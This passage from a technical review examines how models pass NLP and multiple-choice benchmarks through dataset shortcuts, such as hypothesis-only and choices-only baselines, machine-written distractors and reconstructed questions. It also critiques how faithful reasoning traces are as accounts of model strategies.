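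Visual question answering provides larger-scale evidence. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) searched the training set of VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photographs, for simple rules that predict the answer. A rule could use words in the question, objects detected in the image, or both. One rule answers "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training items it applied to. Of about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% combined words with objects.

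Question-only baselines can miss such rules completely. Another rule predicts "skateboarding" if the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the picture contains a skateboard. It was right for 87% of the 31 validation items it matched, but a question-only model never gave that answer for those items and mostly said "baseball".

These rules are harder to fault than code words, since recognising a racket is part of what the benchmark should test. Dancette and colleagues call them shortcuts because they don't take into account the order of the words or the positions of the objects, and therefore fail on some items. For example, the question for one photo with a racket in it is what sport field is in the background, and the correct answer is soccer.

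A benchmark's makers could add a baseline for each such pattern, as Feng and colleagues did with the last noun, but they would have to think of the pattern first. Feng and colleagues liken each baseline to a hypothesis test and consider it infeasible to list every shortcut a model might use.

### Information that a model can use

A baseline can also fail because its model is too weak to use the information in front of it. Suppose naive Bayes, the word-counting classifier that Tsuchiya used, receives both code words of the nine-pair dataset. Each code word occurs in a third of the items with each label. For the pair A and B, the score of every label y is therefore

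P(y) × P(A|y) × P(B|y) = 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27,

and the classifier has to guess. The two words together provide 1.58 bits, but naive Bayes treats them as independent, while the label depends on how they combine.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure of information that takes the model into account. Let V be a family of prediction rules, such as all naive Bayes classifiers or all the functions that a particular neural network can learn. Each rule f takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each label y. The uncertainty that remains when the best rule in V sees the input is

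H_V(Y|X) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y).

The quantity −log₂ f[X](Y) is 0 if the rule gave the correct label a probability of 1. It is 1 bit if that probability was a half and 1.58 bits if it was a third. H_V(Y) is the same minimum when the input is blank, so that the rule can use only the overall frequencies of the labels. The usable information is the difference:

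I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V includes every possible function, this equals the ordinary mutual information. If the input and the label are unrelated, it is zero for any V. Otherwise, it depends on which functions V includes. For the nine pairs, it is 1.58 bits when V includes every function and 0 bits when V includes only naive Bayes classifiers. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain as much information as the originals because an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could recover the text. But a language model that can't break the code can use almost none of that information.

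Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimated this quantity for SNLI. They trained BERT once on the real inputs and once on blank ones, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct labels of held-out items. Averaged over the three labels, the estimates are about 0.57 bits for the hypothesis alone, 0 for the premise alone and 1.19 for both, so the hypothesis alone provides nearly half of the information that BERT can use. When they shuffled the words of both sentences, about 1.11 bits remained, so very little of the information BERT extracts depends on word order. A hypothesis-only score could not reveal this weakness in the dataset.

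Measuring in bits can also uncover cues that leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose that 85% of the items in a two-label dataset are "not entailed", and that half of the hypotheses contain a certain word. The label is "not entailed" for 95% of the items with the word and 75% of those without it. The best guess is "not entailed" either way, so a hypothesis-only model scores the majority baseline of 85%. Yet knowing whether the word is present removes about 0.06 of the 0.61 bits of uncertainty about the label, or a tenth. A dataset could therefore contain a cue of this kind even if the hypothesis-only score equals the majority baseline, as Poliak and colleagues reported for Add-one RTE.

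### Why baselines need rerunning

Adding rules to V can't increase H_V(Y|X), since the best old rule is still available. The usable information therefore stays the same or rises, as long as both the smaller and the larger family can match the overall label frequencies. This is why a baseline score is only a lower bound.

Partial-input scores can differ widely between models. *SWAG* (2018), which introduced a dataset about what happens next in a video, cited fastText's score of 29.0%, with chance at 25%, as evidence that the dataset had few lexical biases. But its best endings-only model scored about 43%, and *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reported that BERT scored 74.8% on SWAG from the endings alone.

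Training can make a similar difference, as it did on MMLU-Pro. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2-7B, a small language model, on visual benchmarks without the images. On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which asks about the objects and layout in videos, the model gave the correct option an average probability of 25.5%. On MMStar, whose makers had selected questions that need the image, the figure was 24.2%, so the two benchmarks looked equally sound. The researchers then split each test set into five parts and repeatedly trained the model on four of them and scored it on the fifth. This raised the figure to 39.1% on VSI-Bench but only to 29.5% on MMStar.

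However, training a small model can't replace testing a more knowledgeable one. On MMMU, a benchmark of illustrated exam questions, Qwen2-7B scored about 34% after the same training, while GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the pictures. The two figures use different scoring rules, so the gap is approximate. Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's success mostly to knowledge from its original training.

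A reassuring baseline score therefore applies only to the models and training methods that produced it. Newer models may pick up cues that an earlier baseline missed, so anyone relying on such a score should rerun the baseline with a model at least as capable as the systems under test. Keeping the older models in the comparison is also worthwhile, because a more flexible model can overfit when there are few training items and score lower. Rerunning can't reveal patterns that depend on the part of the input withheld from the baseline, though. On Feng and colleagues' first dataset, a hypothesis-only model of any strength would still score 33.3%.

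## Models shown only the answer options

A choices-only model solves an easier problem than a hypothesis-only one, because it is always given the right answer along with the wrong ones and only has to pick the option that looks most like a right answer. Two groups did well on a multiple-choice task this way in 2017, a year before the hypothesis-only studies of NLI.

### Story endings without the story

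The Story Cloze task gives a model the first four sentences of a short story and two possible endings, one right and one wrong. In one story, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work, and she tells him to grow up. In the right ending, the girl finds this charming and gives him a second chance. In the wrong one, John is happy about the rejection.

The task's designers tried to keep cues to the answer out of the endings. The same crowd worker wrote both endings of a pair, so differences in style between writers could not reveal the answer, and each ending had to sound sensible out of context. Nine baseline systems scored roughly at chance (50%).

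In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) nevertheless came within 2.3 points of the best result at the time without using the stories. They trained a simple linear classifier on single endings. Its features were the number of words, sequences of four characters, and sequences of up to five words in which part-of-speech tags replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. These features were meant to capture style, although the character sequences must have captured some content too. The classifier labelled 64.5% of single endings correctly. When it chose the ending in each pair that it rated more likely to be right, it scored 72.4%. Cai and colleagues, working at the same time, scored 72.5% with another system that used only the endings.

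Most of the rise from 64.5% to 72.4% comes simply from having two endings to compare. Suppose the classifier's ratings of right and wrong endings follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the expected accuracies are

Φ(d/2) for single endings and Φ(d/√2) for pairs.

An accuracy of 64.5% on single endings implies that d is about 0.74, which gives about 70% on pairs. The remaining two points could be due to chance, since the test set has only 1,871 pairs. They could also come from the precaution of having one person write both endings in a pair, because that person's habits then affect both ratings and largely cancel out in the comparison.

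The right endings were slightly longer than the wrong ones (8.75 words against 8.47) and contained more pronouns, while the wrong ones contained more negative words such as "hates". Schwartz and colleagues also compared the right endings with the original ones, which other workers had written as the last line of their own stories. The classifier told these apart 68.5% of the time, even though both kinds are correct. So the writer's assignment detectably affects the text even when nobody is trying to write something false.

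### Language models with a few examples

Balepur and colleagues were the first to show that language models given only a few examples in the prompt could beat the majority baseline when shown only the answer options. They tested four open models, from Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) to LLaMA-2 (70 billion), on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. The models beat the baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The highest score was LLaMA-2's 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above the baseline.

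The count of 11 is conservative, because a lead counted only if its p-value was below 0.00005, which on ARC's 1,165 questions takes a lead of roughly 7 or 8 points. In 100 of the study's 108 combinations of prompt, model and dataset, over 95% of the answers were usable, so the quarter credit for unusable answers could add at most 1.25 points.

Accuracy rose with size across LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The paper suggests that larger models may exploit artifacts more. But larger models also know more, and general knowledge can help pick out a plausible answer.

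To separate the two explanations, they trained T5-Large, an older and much smaller model, on the options alone. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag, well above LLaMA-2's prompted score, but close to the majority baseline on ARC. They conclude that HellaSwag contains many statistical artifacts, while the prompted models succeed on ARC because of knowledge from pretraining. Their conclusion about HellaSwag is convincing, but the one about ARC is less so, because the harder part of ARC, which they used, has only about 1,100 training questions, compared with about 40,000 for HellaSwag. As with the smallest datasets in Poliak and colleagues' survey, T5 may have had too few examples to learn the regularities that exist.

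Reading comprehension tests normally supply a passage as well as a question, so a model that isn't shown the question can still look for the option that best matches the passage. *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* (2025) rules this out by showing models only the options. They still consistently beat the majority baseline on five benchmarks.

### Does reasoning raise the score?

Newer models can reason in writing before they answer, which might help them infer more from the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models from six families, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They drew 1,000 random questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark covering 285 fields. They gave no worked examples and told each model that the question was missing and that it should use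 "any strategy necessary". Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning.

Every model scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. It helped more often when the question was present, in 27 of the 36 combinations according to the paper's introduction but 25 according to its results section.

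Reasoning may still have had an effect in the remaining 21 combinations. Suppose it changes 14% of a model's answers from wrong to right and 11% from right to wrong, a net gain of 3 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of that gain is about 1.6 points, so it would just miss the usual threshold for significance. Gains of about this size are common in the detailed results for six of the models.

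Those results also show how much depends on the prompt. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger repeated the choices-only test with a standard multiple-choice prompt from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation library. The ARC scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Their prompt, direct | Their prompt, reasoning | Inspect prompt, direct | Inspect prompt, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 45.4 | 41.3 |
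| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 47.9 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 42.6 | 42.0 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 48.6 | 45.9 |

With their own prompt, reasoning raised the ARC scores of five of the six models and the MMLU scores of four. With the Inspect prompt, it raised the ARC scores of only two and the MMLU score of one. Their preliminary explanation is that models declined to answer more often when the prompt didn't urge them to use any strategy. A refusal counted as an error scores zero, while a blind guess would score 25% on average. Part of the apparent effect of reasoning may therefore come from a change in how willing a model is to guess.

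Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option lowered accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons, mostly by a few points, but accuracy never fell below 37%.

Longer reasoning did little to improve choices-only accuracy. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high made its reasoning much longer but its accuracy only slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant gain either. Accuracy also failed to improve significantly when the same models saw the whole question, so the choices-only result doesn't necessarily mean that a model quickly exhausts the information in the options.

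*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) suggests that reasoning has a larger effect. In one of its options-only comparisons, even the weakest reasoning model did better than the strongest non-reasoning model. All but one of its reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, which asks which of two methods would achieve an everyday goal. However, reasoning models also differ from non-reasoning models in other ways, such as age and training. Switching reasoning on and off within one model, as Balepur, Desai and Rudinger did for most of their models, is a cleaner test. In a smaller experiment, they trained one version of a 3-billion-parameter model to answer directly and another to produce reasoning that led to correct answers. Given only the options, the reasoning version did not do much better.

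The most worrying comparison was on SuperGPQA, where GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R, without reasoning, scored nearly as well from the options alone as they did with the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger suggest that shortcuts may account for these models' full-input scores. The questions may instead have been too hard for the models to benefit from reading them. Either way, those scores are poor evidence of graduate-level knowledge. When the models reasoned, the gap between their full-input and choices-only scores widened noticeably.

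### Classifiers trained on current benchmarks

The choices-only classifiers that Chandak and colleagues trained also scored well above chance on benchmarks other than MMLU and MMLU-Pro. On SuperGPQA, their Qwen3-4B classifier scored 34%, where chance is 10%. On MMMU-Pro, a set of illustrated exam questions with ten options each, it scored 51% without the picture or the question.

The MMMU-Pro figure may be too high. The benchmark contains each question in two forms, one with typed text and one as a screenshot or photo, and Chandak and colleagues pooled the two. If a random split put one form in the training half and the other in the test half, the classifier could have memorized the answer.

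Their result on TruthfulQA shows how hard it is to remove such cues. The benchmark asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. In its four-option version, a test-taker could often find the right answer by looking for the odd one out. Its makers responded with a version that has only one wrong option per question, so neither option can be the odd one out. The trained classifier still scored 83% on this version, where chance is 50%.

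Some of the cues are easy to see once the classifier has found them. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine of the ten options are quantities in joules per kelvin, such as "2.3 J/K", and the tenth is "0" with no unit. The answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. The classifier chose it without seeing the question. Gemma 3 27B, a larger model that saw the question, calculated the change for the gas alone, got 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. In a biology question, the correct option lists six cell components, while most of the others list three.

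Chandak and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeBERTa, an older and smaller model. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, MMLU and HellaSwag. On the ten-option MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, it failed to fit its training data and scored no better than always guessing the same option, although Qwen3-4B scored well above that on both.

### Who wrote the wrong options

HellaSwag's high scores probably result from how it was made. People wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the distractors, so a model that can distinguish human writing from machine writing can find the answer without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues point out that HellaSwag was the only one of their three benchmarks made this way.

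Even a weak cue raises accuracy. Suppose 30% of machine-written endings contain a telltale phrase that people never use. A model that discards every ending with such a phrase and guesses among the rest would score about 35% on items with three machine-written distractors, 10 points above chance. Other quirks would raise the score further, and a classifier trained on thousands of items can learn many of them.

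GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag meant to avoid the full benchmark's faults. Prompted models that see only the answer options score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. However, Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%). GoldenSwag still has human-written answers beside machine-written distractors, and the classifier could evidently learn to tell them apart.

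Newer benchmarks often mix options written by different authors in a similar way. MMLU-Pro's builders used GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten. A model that spotted all six added options and guessed among the other four would score 25%, compared with 10% by guessing among all ten. If it did as well on those four as the trained classifier did on MMLU, it would score 39%. The classifier scored 41% on MMLU-Pro. The closeness of these two scores is only suggestive, because MMLU-Pro also dropped many of MMLU's questions and added others from elsewhere.

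Having the same author write all the options doesn't solve the problem. The tool YourBench has a language model write the question, the answer and the distractors from a source document. The trained classifier scored 61% on YourBench's imitation of MMLU and 39% on MMLU itself. The Story Cloze results suggest that this happens because writing a right answer is a different task from writing a wrong one, so the resulting text differs even when one writer does both.

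Chandak and colleagues think that the growing use of machine-written options makes these shortcuts worse, and they cite SuperGPQA, which its makers built with help from language models, as another example. The results are consistent with this view, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of who wrote the distractors, because the questions differ too. A direct test would keep the questions and correct answers fixed, collect one set of distractors from people and another from a model, and train a classifier on each set.

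### Comparing scores across methods

The table below gathers the main scores. The last column is the chance-corrected score as a percentage.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance (%) | Model | Method | Score (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | 2 | 50 | linear classifier | trained | 72.4 | 45 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50 | Qwen3-4B | fine-tuned | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25 | LLaMA-2 70B | few-shot | 58.5 | 45 |
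| HellaSwag | 4 | 25 | T5-Large | fine-tuned | 72.1 | 63 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25 | Qwen3-4B | fine-tuned | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25 | Qwen3-4B | fine-tuned | 93 | 91 |
| ARC | 4 | 25 | GPT-5 | zero-shot | 55.7 | 41 |
| ARC | 4 | 25 | GPT-5 Mini | zero-shot, reasoning | 52.9 | 37 |
| MMLU | 4 | 25 | GPT-5 Mini | zero-shot, reasoning | 49.2 | 32 |
| MMLU | 4 | 25 | Qwen3-4B | fine-tuned | 39 | 19 |
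| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10 | Qwen3-4B | prompted | 23 | 14 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10 | Qwen3-4B | fine-tuned | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10 | Qwen3-4B | fine-tuned | 34 | 27 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10 | Qwen3-4B | fine-tuned | 51 | 46 |

The last column doesn't give a fair ranking of the benchmarks because the scores come from different models. GPT-5 produced the ARC score and a model with 4 billion parameters produced the SuperGPQA score, so the difference between them may not mean that ARC's options reveal more about the answers.

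The methods also detect different cues, because a small model fine-tuned on one dataset learns its writers' habits, while a large prompted model can draw on more general knowledge of which options are plausible.

This explains why neither method always gives the higher score. On HellaSwag, where authorship reveals the answer, the small trained models comfortably beat LLaMA-2. On MMLU, whose questions come largely from human exams, GPT-5 Mini scored 10 points higher when prompted than Qwen3-4B did after training. A benchmark designer who wants to know how much the options reveal should therefore try both methods and use the higher score. Fine-tuning a large model on the options would combine knowledge with training and might well beat either method.

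*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* includes a baseline that uses no language model and picks whichever option was most often the correct answer in the training data. It scored 28.1% on 3,842 test questions, which would be only about 3 points above chance if every question had four options.

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. For current models, *From Small to Large* reports how often they reconstruct a missing medical question, not how often they choose the right option. If a model reconstructed 25% of the questions, answered all of those correctly, and guessed at random among four options on the rest, it would score 25 + 0.25 × 75, or about 44%. Reconstruction rates closely tracked ordinary multiple-choice accuracy. The same knowledge may serve both tasks, but some questions are also easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

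## How models succeed without the question: isolating prompts and reasoning traces

A language model that picks the right option without seeing the question may have memorized the item, relied on a cue in one option, compared the options with each other, or inferred the question. The choices-only score can't distinguish among these four strategies. To tell them apart, researchers have written prompts that allow only one of them, and have read the reasoning that newer models write before they answer.

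### Prompts that only memory can answer

Balepur and colleagues started with memorisation, since benchmark questions circulate on the web and may end up in a model's training data. They gave their four models three prompts that kept the question but removed every difference between the options. For the chromosome item, the prompts would look like this:

| Prompt | What follows the question |
|---|---|
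| Four copies of the gold answer | (A) 46 (B) 46 (C) 46 (D) 46 |
| Empty options | (A) (B) (C) (D) |
| No options | nothing |

The model has to reply with a letter. Knowledge of biology doesn't help, because nothing in the prompt connects 46 with the letter C. A model can beat the majority baseline only if it has memorised the benchmark's answer letters, such as C for this item. Across all the models, benchmarks and prompts, only one result beat the baseline, and by a small margin. Balepur and colleagues therefore found no evidence that memorisation alone explains choices-only accuracy.

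However, all three prompts test whether the model has memorized the correct letter. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts would miss memorization if the model was trained on the test items with the options in a different order. The prompts would also miss it if the training data included the question from a flashcard site, with "46" as the answer and no letters. A model may also recall an item from its options. The choices-only prompt could trigger that recall because it shows all the options, but the three prompts can't because none of them shows the full set.

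Leakage of this broader kind is plausible. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, searched the web for items from 12 benchmarks. A language model judged whether the search results contained the item itself and not just the relevant fact. By this test, 45% of the MMLU items and 47% of the TruthfulQA items were online. When shown the question, ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU items found online and 75% on the rest. Memorization may explain this gap, but widely copied exam questions may also be easier.

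### One option at a time

A model can also find the answer through a cue in a single option. It may have learned, for example, that statements containing "always" are usually wrong. Other cues exist only when the model sees the options together, such as 46 being the only even number in the chromosome item.

To measure the effect of single-option cues, Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was true or false. About half of the worked examples were gold answers labelled "True", and the rest were distractors labelled "False". Each four-option item thus became four separate judgements. To make the results comparable with choices-only accuracy, they converted the four judgements into one score. If the model calls k options true, the score is

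- 0.25 if k = 0, as for a random guess;
- 0 if k is at least 1 but the gold answer is not among the k options;
- 1/k if the gold answer is among them.

An example in Balepur and colleagues' slides asks which numbers make x³ + 2x + 2 equal to zero modulo 7, where multiples of 7 count as zero. The options are "1", "2", "2, 3" and "6". The gold answer is "2, 3", because the expression equals 14 for x = 2 and 35 for x = 3. The first row below is the outcome in the slides, and the other rows show how different judgements would be scored.

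| "1" | "2" | "2, 3" (gold) | "6" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | True | False | 1 |
| False | True | True | False | 1/2 |
| False | True | False | False | 0 |
| False | False | False | False | 0.25 |

A model can't raise its expected score by answering "True" more often. If it picks k options at random, the gold answer is among them with probability k/4, in which case the model scores 1/k, so the expected score is always 1/4.

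On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they saw each option alone than when they saw all four together. Balepur and colleagues conclude that cues in individual options don't fully explain choices-only accuracy and that the models probably also compare options. They left Falcon out of this comparison because it judged single options very poorly.

Results on HellaSwag were mixed. LLaMA-2 again did better with all four endings than with one, even when the one ending came with the question. Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one ending at a time. That fits HellaSwag's mix of human and machine writing, since a single ending can show whether a person or a machine wrote it. Balepur and colleagues also suggest that these two models struggled with the longer four-ending prompt.

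The gap on ARC and MMLU is weaker evidence that models compare options than it appears, because the scoring rule ignores how confident the model is. A model that calls both 46 and 47 true but is much surer of 46 scores 1/2, although it would choose 46 if it had to pick one. On Story Cloze, Schwartz and colleagues' classifier scored 64.5% on single endings and 72.4% on pairs. If a model that calls neither of two options true scores 1/2, the rule gives 1 when both judgements are right, 1/2 when one is, and 0 when neither is, so the classifier would average 64.5%. The rule would therefore have shown a gap of about 8 points, even though the classifier rates every ending separately and never uses a cue such as "the only even number".

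Random variation in the models' output also accounts for part of the gap. When Balepur and colleagues made LLaMA-2 always produce its most probable answer, its single-option scores rose on all three benchmarks, though not enough to match its choices-only accuracy. A fairer test would select the option for which the model gives "True" the highest probability.

### Reconstructing the question

For question inference, Balepur and colleagues used two prompts. In the first, the model received the four options and wrote a question to go with them. In the second, it received its own question with the same options and answered it like any other item.

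In the second step, the model could ignore the question it had inferred and choose from the options alone. As a control, Balepur and colleagues replaced the inferred question with a random one from the test set. Accuracy was higher with the inferred question in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, which suggests that the models used it. But a random question may mislead a model, so some of the difference may come from the control lowering accuracy.

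On ARC and MMLU, the two-step method scored about as well as the choices-only prompt. On HellaSwag, it did better for three of the four models. But two methods can have the same accuracy and succeed on different items, so Balepur and colleagues also measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of items on which both methods were right or both were wrong, and pₑ is the share expected if their results were unrelated. Kappa averaged 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both methods scored 45%, pₑ would be 0.45² + 0.55², or about 0.51, and they would have the same outcome on about 66% of items at a kappa of 0.32. The methods overlap but are clearly not the same, and some of the overlap may arise because certain items are easy by any method.

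*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* tested two strategies on reading comprehension items stripped of both passage and question: discarding wrong options one by one, and inferring a passage that would justify an option. Both came close to choices-only accuracy, and the paper presents this as a sign of genuine reasoning. Here too, similar accuracy is only weak evidence for that explanation.

Balepur and colleagues then read 100 of LLaMA-2's attempts on ARC, half of which had ended in the gold answer. They checked whether any option answered the inferred question and, if so, whether that question matched the original:

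| Final answer | Attempts | Inferred question answerable | Matched the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 50 | 43 | 18 (42% of 43) |
| Not gold | 50 | 41 | 0 |

The two questions counted as a match if they tested the same knowledge, and none of LLaMA-2's matches used the original's exact words. The match rate among comparable cases was 38% for Falcon and Mixtral and 18% for Phi-2, the smallest model.

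Mixtral came close to the original question when given the options glass bottle, metal can, plastic bottle and apple core. It inferred that the question was which item was most likely to be biodegradable, and the original was which would decay fastest. From the options aluminium, copper, plastic and water, LLaMA-2 inferred that the question was which was the best conductor of electricity and chose copper, but the original was which was least likely to let electricity flow. Some inferred questions led to the right answer without matching the original. From kidney, heart, gill and skin, Mixtral inferred that the question was which organ a fish was most likely to have and correctly chose the gill, though the original was which organ in fish does the job of the human lung.

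In a random sample of 100 attempts by LLaMA-2, 28 questions matched the original, 57 were answerable but didn't match, and 15 were unanswerable. If LLaMA-2 answered about half of the items correctly, 28 matches would account for more than half of its successes, compared with 18 of 50 in the first sample. The difference could come from chance or from how strictly the annotators defined a match, and it suggests that the 42% is only a rough figure.

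Balepur and colleagues also had a person answer these inferred questions with the help of Google. When the inferred question didn't match the original, the person chose the gold answer 29.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that even the wrong questions tend to point to the gold answer. But random guessing would score 25%, with a standard error between 5 and 6 points for 57 cases, so the result is well within the range expected by chance.

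### Did the question come before the answer?

Much of the contrast between 18 matches and none is inevitable, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that inferring the question leads to the right answer. A model that reconstructs "Which of these will decay fastest?" will normally choose the apple core, so a match will rarely lead to a wrong answer.

The question a model writes can also match the original without having helped the model find the answer. The apple core stands out because the other three options, a glass bottle, a metal can and a plastic bottle, are containers. A model might choose it for that reason and then write a question to fit. Given those alternatives, that question could easily be about decay. Balepur and colleagues' prompt asks for the question first, but a model may already favour an option while writing it.

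One check would be to mark the gold answer in advance and ask the model to write a question for it. If those questions matched the originals about as often as the ones in the experiment, the match rate would be little evidence of how the model chose its answer. If they matched much less often, the case that the model infers the question would be stronger.

### What models write when the question is missing

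The models in that study answered without visible reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger collected reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its final answer, from their choices-only experiments. They analysed 180 traces on ARC, 60 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The sample included both correct and incorrect answers. One researcher read the traces in two rounds and sorted what the models did into five strategies:

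| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Accepting "need energy to survive" because it is universally true |
| Eliminating options | Rejecting an option because spiders don't eat grass and rabbits don't eat mice |
| Noting patterns | Observing that three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | Concluding that the question asks for the best way to ensure reliable results |
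| Using shallow cues | Picking 1.5 because it is the only value with a 5 in it and so the "messiest" |

A single trace can combine several of these strategies, such as using a pattern in the options to infer possible questions and using expectations about exams to choose between them. In one trace, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal. It generated a question to fit each, then chose trees, giving the reason that renewability is the more common topic in school tests.

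Balepur, Desai and Rudinger regard only the shallow cues as clearly problematic, because the other strategies use skills that such questions test or more demanding ones. Sorting the strategies into these categories takes judgement. Noticing that trees are the only renewable resource counts as a pattern, while picking a car engine because it is the only option not found in a kitchen counts as shallow. Both involve finding the odd one out, but only renewability is a likely topic for a science question.

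They then used logistic regression to test whether any strategy predicted success. They report in the main text that two features predicted failure on ARC: shallow cues, and answers that the trace did not support. The detailed results support this only for shallow cues (p = 0.002), as the p-value for unsupported answers is 0.067. The estimated coefficient for shallow cues is −0.70, which roughly halves the odds of success, so an even chance of being right would drop to about one in three. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure.

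Even the ARC result may be less certain than its p-value implies. The log-odds of success estimated from n traces have a variance of at least 4/n, so comparing two models with 60 traces each should give a standard error for the difference of at least √(4/60 + 4/60), or about 0.37. The reported value is 0.14, which would require about 400 traces per model. It may be this small because the regression counted each trace several times. If all the standard errors should be 2.6 times as large, the estimate for shallow cues is about 1.2 standard errors from zero, and chance could easily explain it.

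Even if the association held up, it would have more than one explanation. Shallow cues may mislead the models, or the models may rely on them only when the options offer nothing better. The result could also be different for a benchmark such as HellaSwag, where superficial differences do reveal the answer.

### Why 42% and 83% are not comparable

Some traces included a guess at the hidden question, and Balepur, Desai and Rudinger compared these guesses with the original questions. On ARC, 83% matched when the model's answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. As with LLaMA-2, much of this difference is inevitable.

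The 83% is not directly comparable with the earlier 42%, because the two studies selected their cases differently. LLaMA-2 had to write a question for every item, however little the options suggested. The reasoning models could use any strategy, so they probably guessed at the question mainly when the options made it easy. Models may also have become better at reconstructing questions, since the later study used much stronger ones, but the difference between the two figures doesn't show by how much.

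The percentages also have different denominators. The 42% is a share of the 43 successes with an answerable question, and those matches make up 36% of all 50 successes. The 83% is a share of only the successes whose traces contained an inferred question. If half of the successful traces contained one, matches would make up about 42% of all successes, much closer to LLaMA-2's 36%. A reasoning trace can also contain several possible questions, as the one about trees did, which gives it more chances to include the right one.

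A fair comparison would have both generations of models write one question for each of the same items and count matches over all of them. LLaMA-2's random sample comes closest to this, with 28 matches in 100. The 25% rate in *From Small to Large* is for medical questions, which are much harder than ARC's school science.

### Can the traces be trusted?

The evidence from reasoning traces depends on whether they are faithful, meaning that they describe how the model reached its answer. A model can instead reach an answer in some other way and produce a plausible justification for it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger therefore ran three checks, and the traces passed all of them.

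They first compared each model's answers with and without reasoning, because if reasoning had changed most of the answers, the traces could not explain what the models do when they answer directly. The models kept their original answers far more often than chance would predict. But we would also expect this if the answer was already determined before the reasoning began and the trace only justified it.

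The researchers then gave the traces to GPT-5 and asked which option the model had chosen. GPT-5 identified the option correctly more than 90% of the time, so the traces nearly always support the answers that follow them. But a justification written after the fact would support the answer just as well. GPT-5 could not tell from the traces whether the answers were correct.

In the most direct check, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger took 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly without the question and changed the options of each in one of four ways. They duplicated the correct option, added a near-copy of it, replaced an option with nonsense such as "banana", or made the correct option false. A model failed if it kept its answer without mentioning the change in its trace, but no model did this.

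In one altered item, two of the four options were "an electron". In its trace, the model noted the repetition, suggested that it might mark electrons as the intended answer, and chose one of the two. The model stated this shallow cue openly, but the cue was very conspicuous. The cues that worry benchmark designers are much subtler, such as a slight difference in length or phrasing between right and wrong options. A model could respond to these without mentioning them, and the check doesn't test for that. It also counts a changed answer as a pass, even if the trace gives no sign of why the answer changed. With 42 items and no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7%, even for alterations as obvious as these.

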